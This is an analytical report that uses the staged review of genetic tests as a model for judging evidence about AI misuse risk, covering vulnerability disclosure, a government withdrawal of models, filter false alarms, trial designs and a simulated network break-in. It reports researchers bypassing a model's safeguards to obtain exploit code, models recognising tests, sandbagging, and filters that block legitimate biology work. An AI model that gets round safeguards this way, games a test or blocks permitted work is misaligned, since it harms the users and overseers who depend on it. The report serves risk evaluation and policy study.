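The lag in hacking seems longer than the lag in general ability, so a general index would suggest that a substitute will arrive sooner than it will. The lag in hacking is also shrinking from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. A few months can still mean a big difference in capability when models improve this fast. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American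 models.

Someone who switches to such a model may face no refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

A lag of six months changes the worked example, because the share of blocked users who switch to an equally good model will rise over time. If 10% can switch in the first six months and 90% can afterwards, the safeguard averts 5.4 points at first and 0.6 points later. Over two years, three quarters of its benefit comes in the first six months.

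These lags measure when a substitute exists, which is earlier than when attackers adopt it. Some criminals kept using Claude this year although open-weight models were available, perhaps because a hosted model is easier to run. But those cases come from Anthropic, which can't see the criminals who had already left. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that a less protected model from a rival could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

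Restrictions on the newest models therefore mostly buy time, and how much that time is worth depends on what defenders do with it.

### Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It let selected companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, while keeping the model from the public. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

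| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a fix, but a critical count puts the figure at about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the status of each entry in Anthropic's public ledger and found only 217 marked fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws.

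Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains much of the difference. The 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes since early September, but the count on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from the 421 released fixes that Garrity (2026) recorded at that time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Progress was slow, but the claim that it had almost stopped depends on VulnCheck's less complete count.

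Many of the reports were also recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in those two months, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a lagging indicator. But a released fix protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

Checking and repairing flaws takes human work, and AI has so far mostly added to it. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company is still limited by how many findings its people can validate. The company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Curl is only one project, but the severity ratings in the ledger show a similar problem. Among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or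 critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

These counts exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic has reported that one release by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Of these, only the bank case is plainly an averted harm. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details, and disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

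If other models can find the same flaws, some of these fixes would have happened without Glasswing. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and some of the 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates may be flaws that other people had already reported. But attackers could use those models too, which would make an early fix more valuable.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are useful to them. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.1% to 1.6%, so it could equal the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. The 440 unexploited flaws would also include any that users patched before attackers noticed them. We would therefore see a low rate of exploitation whether Glasswing had worked or the flaws it found had never mattered.

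### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government took a much blunter step in June. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for trusted security partners, with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before any foreign person used either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

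The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. All of those models stayed available during the withdrawal.

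That is good evidence that withdrawing Fable did not remove the particular ability in the report. Anthropic ran the comparison and had a commercial reason to want this result, but other people can repeat the comparison. The withdrawal may still have had some benefit, because the report covered only a few routine tasks and Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at hacking than any other.

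The government never published a claim precise enough to test. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) says it was unclear what had persuaded officials to reverse it.

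As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the withdrawal did to attacks. A study would have faced several obstacles:

- The public had used Fable for only three days, so there was almost no "before" period in which it could have caused attacks.
- Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 11 in 19 days. Chance alone would move a count of 11 anywhere between 5 and 18, so even a fall by half could go unnoticed.
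- Flaws usually take weeks or months to go from publication to known exploitation, so attacks prepared in June might appear in September.
- GLM-5.2 came out during the same weeks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work.

A useful study would have needed daily counts of attempted attacks, such as those on decoy computers, starting months earlier. It would also have needed a comparison group of attacks that Fable couldn't help with, and records from other AI companies showing whether suspicious users arrived after 12 June. The companies could have shared these records as totals, without naming anyone.

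The harm to defenders from losing Mythos would have been easier to measure. Some American partners got it back on 26 June while others waited, so researchers could have compared how many flaws each group fixed in the following weeks. But the government chose which partners went first, and those organizations may already have been better at fixing flaws.

### What a restriction costs

Medical screening harms people in several ways, all of which have counterparts in restrictions on AI. Healthy people get false alarms and follow-up tests they don't need. Some people get treatment for a condition that would never have made them ill. Others get a false all-clear and ignore their symptoms.

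False alarms are the most visible drawback of safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology questions were sent to a weaker model, including people's questions about their own lab results. In August, Anthropic reported that a better filter had cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The new hacking filter from June also interrupts more harmless programming.

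A filter produces many false alarms even when it is accurate, because malicious requests are so rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It flags about 5,000 harmless requests to catch 10 dangerous ones. If the developer removes 85% of those false alarms, 750 remain, and 98.7% of all alarms are still false. (These figures are illustrative.)

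Users can't complain about a filter they don't know exists. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on some AI research, which Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised and made the restriction visible. Anthropic also now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which reduces those customers' privacy.

The medical comparison fails because a patient who risks a false alarm might also be the one whose life the screening saves, and can decide whether to take that risk. A virologist whose questions a filter blocks is held back to protect other people, and has no say in it. Doctors deal with false alarms by running a confirmatory test, and the nearest equivalent is checking a researcher's identity and then loosening the filter. Anthropic has started a programme of this kind for life scientists.

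Restrictions can also slow defence. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks in June. Early access can slow defence too, because maintainers who spend hours on mistaken reports have less time for real flaws. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, a change Cornelißen attributes to the number of reports arriving. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts expect repair to remain the bottleneck as more defenders get access.

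False reassurance could do the most harm. Suppose that, without a filter, a developer would release a model that adds 7.5 percentage points to attackers' chance of success. Because it trusts its filter to stop 80% of attackers, it instead releases a model that adds 20 points. Ignoring substitutes, 4 points remain if the filter works as expected. If it stops only half of attackers, 10 points remain, which is worse than releasing the weaker model without a filter.

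### Studies that developers could run

The National Academies consider controlled trials the ideal evidence of a genetic test's utility, but accept that trials aren't always feasible and that a well-run study of a weaker type can be worth more than a badly run trial. Both points also apply to evidence that acting on a capability evaluation's result reduces risk.

A trial could give volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and randomly assign them either the unprotected model or the protected one. Everyone could also use any other public model, so the result would account for people switching to one. But detecting a fall from 32.5% to 29.5% would take about 3,700 people per group.

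Measuring the assumptions separately is far cheaper. Suppose 100 people try the protected model. It stops 80 of them, and 40 of those 80 find an equally good substitute. The 95% intervals are 71% to 87% for the share blocked and 39% to 61% for the share who switch. If the 7.5-point estimate is right, combining the extremes of these intervals implies that the safeguard would avert between 2.1 and 4.0 of those points. That is precise enough to tell a useful safeguard from a useless one. The main weakness is that volunteers may give up sooner than someone who has spent months planning an attack.

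Other designs use changes that developers make anyway:

| Design | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout of a filter | Accounts get the new filter in random order over several weeks | Attackers may hold several accounts; misuse is rare; some accounts stay less protected for longer |
| Before-and-after comparison | Researchers compare attacks before and after a restriction, alongside attacks it shouldn't affect | Other models come out at the same time; attacks appear late; short restrictions give small counts |
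| Staggered early access for defenders | Organizations that apply get the model in random order | Partners share fixes with those still waiting; applicants may be more capable than other organizations |
| Follow-up of refused users | The developer contacts a random sample whose requests its filter blocked | Malicious users won't answer honestly |

A staggered rollout would be easiest to justify when a developer is loosening a filter that blocks too much. In August, Anthropic could have given the improved biology filter to a random half of its users first and compared how much legitimate work the two groups completed. This would have given a good estimate of how much the old filter hindered legitimate work, but revealed little about the misuse it prevented.

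When Anthropic later extended Mythos access to 150 more organizations through Glasswing, it could also have randomized the order in which they joined. If 10% of organizations suffer a serious break-in each year and early access halves that, a study would need about 430 per group to detect the difference, so 150 in total is far too few. But every organization has flaws to repair, so 75 per group might well be enough to show whether early access speeds up repairs.

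## Deciding what to do when a stage lacks evidence

In late 2026, a developer whose model gets a worrying score usually finds less evidence at each later stage. There are many evaluation scores, but only a few trials have measured uplift, and only one of those was a large laboratory trial. Evidence of harm comes mostly from forecasts and incident reports, and almost nobody has measured whether acting on a result reduces risk. The developer can't avoid a decision by waiting for researchers to fill these gaps, because releasing the model in the meantime is also a decision.

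EGAPP, the panel that issued recommendations on genetic tests, often lacked enough evidence to recommend for or against a test. *Improving the efficiency and relevance of evidence-based recommendations* (Veenstra, Piper and colleagues, 2013) reports that of the first eight tests the panel judged, it recommended two, opposed one and found insufficient evidence for five.

### How EGAPP handled gaps

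EGAPP's early reviews took a lot of time and money, and often found very little evidence to review. The panel tried shorter reviews, but these grew as long as the full ones because a reliable recommendation needed nearly everything. It then changed the order of the work:

1. A staff member spends about a day looking for studies of clinical validity. If there are fewer than two, the panel can label the test "not currently reviewable" and stop.
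2. If there are enough studies, reviewers assess clinical validity before the other stages.
3. They put rough numbers on what would happen if doctors used the test, with a best case, a worst case and a case in between. This is called scenario modelling, and its purpose is to find "fatal flaws", such as the lack of any treatment.
4. Tests that survive get a full review of analytic validity and clinical utility. If no study has measured utility directly, reviewers can build a formal decision model from the best available evidence and vary its assumptions.

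Veenstra and colleagues admit that the two-study minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and the panel can accept one large, well-conducted study instead. They start with clinical validity because laboratories seldom publish data on their tests' accuracy, while studies linking variants to diseases are fairly common. If a test predicts a disease, that is also some evidence that it measures the variant properly.

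This order could save a lot of work, as with the test for choosing antidepressants. No study had reported a link between patients' gene variants and how well they did on the drugs. Calonge, Klein and Berg (2014), in *The EGAPP initiative*, say this gap could have led reviewers to conclude that even a trial of the test's utility was premature.

Analytic validity still has to be checked eventually. Calonge and colleagues warn that clinical trials can rest on false assumptions about it, and mention the harm that followed when Duke University ran trials based on flawed research. They also accept that a panel that relies on weaker studies will be wrong more often. Such a panel therefore needs a plan for filling the gaps in evidence, and must be willing to change its recommendation if later studies contradict it.

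### What these rules would mean for AI

A developer could easily copy the one-day search by looking for studies that compare a benchmark's scores with what people achieve using the model. The developer would probably find such studies for the Virology Capabilities Test, since novices have taken it with and without AI, and the Active Site trial used a model that scored very well on it. Many other benchmarks probably have no such studies.

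When EGAPP sets a genetic test aside, doctors carry on with ordinary care, but a developer that sets a benchmark aside may release the model with no test of that danger. A lack of studies is a good reason to stop basing decisions on a benchmark's scores, but the developer then needs another way to test for the danger.

Starting with predictive validity makes less sense for AI, because there are many scores and few trials. Testers should first score a do-nothing agent and read a sample of transcripts. Both take much less time than preparing a trial, and either might reveal a fault that would have made the trial pointless. After that, EGAPP's order is sensible, because a more precise score wouldn't settle disagreements like the one in SaferAI's malware workshop.

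EGAPP's inference from a later stage to an earlier one works only when the later result is positive. If a trial finds large uplift, the model must have some of the capability, even if the benchmark is flawed. A trial that finds no uplift is harder to interpret, because newer models may not repeat the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the Active Site records.

Scenario modelling is the easiest rule to transfer. In the earlier example of a misuse filter, the model added 7.5 percentage points to attackers' chance of success, and the filter averted between 0.4 and 7.4 of those points. If averting 7.4 points wouldn't justify the filter, the developer can drop the idea without a study. If averting 0.4 points would justify it, the developer can go ahead. Otherwise, the developer needs to find out how many blocked users switch to another model. The same exercise would have exposed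 a problem with the June order that took Fable 5 offline, because an open-weight model could already find the software flaws that prompted the order.

EGAPP was especially cautious when doctors would use a test to withhold treatment. One test of tumour genes identified women with breast cancer who were unlikely to benefit from chemotherapy. The panel found enough evidence of clinical validity, but some of these women might still have lived longer with chemotherapy. The panel could not weigh that risk against the side effects the others would avoid, so it concluded that the evidence was insufficient, although doctors already commonly used the test. Likewise, a developer that cites low scores as a reason to release a model without safeguards needs to estimate the harm in the cases where the scores are wrong, even if there are few of them.

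### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk compared with other computer systems. He welcomed the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, had also called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers took a more moderate position that year, asking for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

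Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a fuller case against early restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They say that an intervention needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The order against Fable, issued about a month later, arguably did all three.

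Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument is that such restrictions don't work for long. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a restriction effective, a government would have to extend it to open-weight models and perhaps to published research. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, even though encryption later made online banking possible.

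*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by the same writers, also rejects cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI risk can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The wide spread of answers in the outbreak survey supports this point.

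Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth launch, after nine successful missions. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure risk as high as 28% per launch, by the same calculation as for a model that fails every task.

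They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it can't show that any particular request for evidence is unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with an AI system from rules about how they go about it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing limits on what developers may do, but is a reason to adopt the procedural rules, because those produce evidence and cost little. They list 15 such procedural rules, and judged in February 2025 that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one.

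Kapoor and Narayanan also support incident reporting, whistleblower protections and legal protection for outside researchers. The disagreement is therefore about burdensome restrictions meant to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may be left exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend a policy, but it gives an example from 2025. When testing could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, several developers released the models with extra safeguards.

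That was a reasonable response to weak evidence, because a developer can loosen a filter later if it turns out to be unnecessary. The same evidence would be a much weaker basis for a permanent ban. For rare and irreversible harms, nobody should have to wait for a first disaster before acting. But anyone can describe a disaster that would come without warning, so the case for acting early still needs support from the other stages, such as a sound measurement and a plausible harm pathway.

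Some measures are worthwhile even if the evidence about AI turns out to be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and more cybersecurity help for hospitals and schools. DNA screening works the same way whichever model an attacker used, so a user blocked from one model can't evade it by switching to another. The main difficulty is getting many agencies and companies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of this.

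### Regular trials, with safeguards built first

In a February 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, suggested running uplift trials separately from model releases, about twice a year at first, with several models in each. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is far too short for a trial. They would still use benchmarks for every release, and the trials would show how well those scores predict how much the models help real people. The Active Site trial also established how well novices do without AI, which makes later results easier to interpret.

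The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, so money is not the main obstacle. Testers can cheaply rerun a benchmark on each new model. But much of the value of benchmarks came from showing that models were still worse than experts, and Righetti points out that models now overtake most benchmarks within months. He suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials or government institutes could run them.

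He also says that most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little cost. That is true if everyone can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial, but such a trial can't show which model helped. Measuring each model's effect requires a separate group for each model. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 25%, a trial with four model groups and an internet-only group would need about 230 people.

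Speed may be a bigger problem. If a model comes out just after one trial begins, the next might not start for six months, and it would then run for about two months. If the analysis took another six months, as it did for Active Site, the result would arrive 14 months after the model's release. Righetti mentions the possibility of a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. This would shorten the wait for a trial to start, but not the analysis.

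Developers can't wait for a trial before they start building safeguards. Righetti separates when to start building them from when they have to work reliably. Filters for biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a developer starts only after a trial finds uplift, it must either delay its next model or rush the filter. Using a filter early also gives the developer time to reduce false alarms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, although until then those false alarms block some requests from legitimate biologists.

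### When a release can't be reversed

Releasing a model before the trial, as Righetti's plan allows, is acceptable only if the developer can tighten the model's safeguards afterwards, the risk in the meantime is tolerable, and the next trial isn't too far away. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can usually meet the first condition, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

The following example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a trial will settle the question in six months. If the developer restricts a harmless model, users lose $5 million of benefits a month, or $30 million by the time the trial clears it. If it releases a dangerous one, the net harm is $10 million a month when the stakes are low and $100 million when they are high. With a hosted model the harm stops after six months, when the developer adds the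 restriction. With an open-weight model it continues for three years, until newer models make this one irrelevant. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Situation | Expected cost of restricting a harmless model | Expected cost of releasing a dangerous one | Cheaper error to risk | Restrict if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, hosted | $27 million | $6 million | Releasing | 33% |
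| Low stakes, open-weight | $27 million | $36 million | Restricting | 8% |
| High stakes, hosted | $27 million | $60 million | Restricting | 5% |
| High stakes, open-weight | $27 million | $360 million | Restricting | 0.8% |

The last column is *A* / (*A* + *B*), where *A* is the full loss from restricting a harmless model and *B* is the full loss from releasing a dangerous one. In the low-stakes case, the same 10% chance that the model is dangerous justifies releasing a hosted model but holding back an open-weight one.

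In all four situations in the table, two people who put the chance of danger at 10% and 30% would make the same choice, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before acting. This also partly answers the objection that nobody can estimate these probabilities.

The availability of other models can change the decision. If attackers could do half of the harm with another model anyway, wrongly releasing the low-stakes open-weight model would cost $18 million instead of $36 million, and releasing it would become the better choice.

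The calculation stops being useful for the worst catastrophes. If wrongly releasing a model would cost $1 trillion, a developer should restrict it whenever the chance of danger is above 0.003%. Nobody can tell a chance of 0.003% from one ten times smaller, so almost any restriction would seem justified. The developer of an open-weight model can do better than guess by hosting the model first and publishing its parameters only after a trial. This delays researchers and companies that need their own copy, and the delay is easiest to justify when no comparable model is available.

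Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because a developer can tighten its filter but can't take back a protocol that someone has already saved. Tightening also does less good once attackers can switch to an open-weight model of similar ability. In hacking, open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up. If biology follows the same pattern, a trial that takes 14 months to report will often come too late to guide the safeguards on the models it tested. Cutting the time spent on analysis would therefore improve Righetti's plan more than adding models would.

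### Developers who test their own products

According to the National Academies, EGAPP ranked evidence on four levels and put unpublished data from a test's manufacturer on the lowest. It also put expert opinion on that level for clinical validity and utility. By this standard, most of the evidence on AI uplift among trained scientists is weak because it comes from developers' own system cards, and much of the evidence on harm is weak because it comes from forecasts.

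The panel also protected its own independence. A separate group of stakeholders, which included industry and patient representatives, wanted more say in the reviews than the panel thought compatible with a strict assessment of evidence, and the group disbanded. Calonge and colleagues regret this and think that clearer roles from the start might have preserved a valuable relationship.

Developers have to take part in AI testing because they control the models and know the most about them, but they also have reasons not to investigate too thoroughly. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger could later be used against them in court. A developer that never wrote down its doubts would therefore look safer than one that investigated them. Casper and colleagues propose that the law should require both internal and independent risk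 assessments, and that outside testers should report their methods and how much access they had.

Outside testers may not be independent either if the developer pays them or can stop them from publishing. Pooled funding, which Righetti suggests, would help because no single company could threaten to withdraw all the money. Until more independent trials exist, a developer's admission that it could not rule out a danger generally deserves more weight than its assurance that a model is safe. The admission usually leads to burdensome restrictions, although it can also make the model look powerful.

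### Where genetics stops being a guide

Attackers respond to safeguards by rewording their requests or moving to another model, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. A finding that a safeguard works can therefore become false as soon as people start trying to get around it. A laboratory that can read the gene variant C282Y accurately this year can expect to do so next year, because the variant doesn't change in response to being detected.

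AI evidence also goes out of date much faster than medical evidence. Calonge and colleagues complained that genetic reviews could be outdated by the time they were published, but the US clearinghouse for medical guidelines required an update only every five years. Newer AI models arrive within months. The National Academies explain that a new medical test may not need its own evidence of utility if it is at least as accurate as an established one and leads to the same treatment. Evidence from one AI model could carry over to a similar one in the same way, but only after several trials have shown that similar scores go with similar uplift.

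Research on rare genetic diseases faces a similar shortage of outcomes. For these diseases, the National Academies describe databases that pool cases from many places, and suggest decision modelling where ordinary studies aren't possible. AI companies could pool records of attempted attacks and near misses. But no AI-enabled pandemic has happened yet, so a model of that risk will depend on judgement for longer than a model of a rare disease.

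Despite all these differences, it still makes sense to separate the stages as EGAPP did, because a good score can't make up for missing evidence of harm. It also makes sense to look for fatal flaws before paying for a large study. The panel's verdict of "insufficient evidence" is useful too, because the panel usually said what to do in the meantime. For example, it discouraged doctors from using the antidepressant test until further trials were done, but encouraged more work on the tumour test.

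AI developers should not adopt the assumption from genetic testing that doing nothing is the safe choice while evidence is missing. Doing nothing usually means ordinary care in the case of a genetic test, but for an AI model it may mean a release that nobody can reverse. A developer with insufficient evidence of uplift could instead keep its biology filter on, name the date of the next trial, and commit to loosening the filter if the confidence interval for the gain in success lies entirely below ten percentage points.

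## One claim appraised from start to finish: AI break-ins to a simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI considers this support for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, the highest in the company's framework. The evidence of capability is unusually strong, but there is much less evidence for the later stages.

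The network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but it planted none in this one. A run counted as a success if the model obtained the stored password data for the main administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

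| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Some headlines, including Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), gave the time of the fastest run, which was about a third of the median.

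### The narrow claim and the broad one

AISI's result can support a narrow claim about one network or a broad one about companies in general:

| | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Taking control of the research part of Zero Energy | Breaking into well-defended companies |
| **Actor** | The model, given one goal | Criminals using the model |
| **Harm pathway** | From a foothold inside the network to administrator control | From first entry to stolen data or a ransom |
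| **Comparison** | GPT-5.6 Sol | The tools criminals already have |
| **Safeguards** | Off | On, as in the public version |
| **Decision** | How to rate the model | Whether to withdraw it |

The "Critical" rating falls between the two. AISI's result concerns one of OpenAI's two criteria for that rating, which is that a model can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The evidence supports some parts of this criterion better than others.

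The attacks seem to have been novel. AISI says the models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. The models also chose their own methods, although capturing a named account is a narrower goal than "steal this company's research". The network was hardened in the sense that experts had reviewed its design, but nobody was defending it. The claim that the attacks were "end-to-end" has the weakest support, because the models started with more access than AISI intended and stopped once they had control.

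### What the setup error and the number of runs change

Refusals, weak elicitation and sandbagging only lower scores, so they can't explain the 23 successes, but they could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The answers are unlikely to have leaked, because AISI had never used the network before and kept the models off the internet.

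GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). For GPT-6 Astra, the lower limit is 76%, or 66% if we count the interrupted run as a failure.

All these runs attacked the same network, though, and companies' networks differ. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened company networks, one success in one try would show only that the model can beat at least 5% of them, by the same calculation. Beating five out of five randomly chosen networks would raise that minimum to 55%.

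The model's lower scores on other tests are a reason not to generalise from the perfect score. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, tested the model on challenges built from real systems. The model solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none at the "Elite" level. *GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical blog post by the company noze, points out that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but 39.0% on a version using flaws from the previous three months. These results fit a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor but still fails at most of the hardest tasks.

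The setup error matters more than the number of runs. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. They had no login details, but AISI says that they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold. The chance of a complete break-in is

*P*(foothold) × *P*(control | foothold),

and AISI measured only the second term. If the model had a 60% chance of getting a foothold, its chance of a complete break-in would be between 47% and 60%. If it had a 10% chance, the range would be 8% to 10%. Nobody should quote the 100% success rate for attacks that start outside the network.

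The test still provides evidence about attacks in which the attacker is already inside the network. AISI plans to separate the two cases in its next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on a corrected network would cost about $2,000 in computing, so there is little reason not to do them.

The mistake also got past a design review, so there may be others. AISI did not deliberately build in an attack route, so it has no intended solution to compare with the models' attacks. Specialists would have to check whether each weakness the models used could exist in a real company or came from the way AISI built the simulation.

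Progress since the spring is hard to quantify. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder but can't say by how much. Zero Energy took five months to build and was saturated on first use. Since both Astra models always succeed, only time and cost can now distinguish them.

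### What separates Zero Energy from a defended company

Most of the differences between Zero Energy and a defended company made the models' task easier:

| Difference from a defended company | Probable effect on the result | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, was responding | Made success easier | Runs against a team that can shut the model out |
| The models started with internal access | Made success easier | Runs that start outside |
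| AISI turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation | Probably made success easier | Runs on equipment that supports them |
| Software patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully patched company, but realistic for many others | Runs with current patches |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to navigate | Copies of several real companies' networks |
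| The run ended at administrator control | Made success easier | A longer task, such as removing dummy files unnoticed |

AISI's simulated network had no security team, which is probably its most important difference from a real company's network. Speed hardly mattered in the test because nobody was watching, but it could decide the outcome against a real team. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. GPT-6.2 Astra would get through a run of median length (15.4 hours) 20% of the time, and the slower GPT-6 Astra only 1% of the time. If the team's chance were 2% an hour, the figures would be 73% and 42%. These detection rates are illustrative, and a model may do some of its work on its own machine, where the team can't see it.

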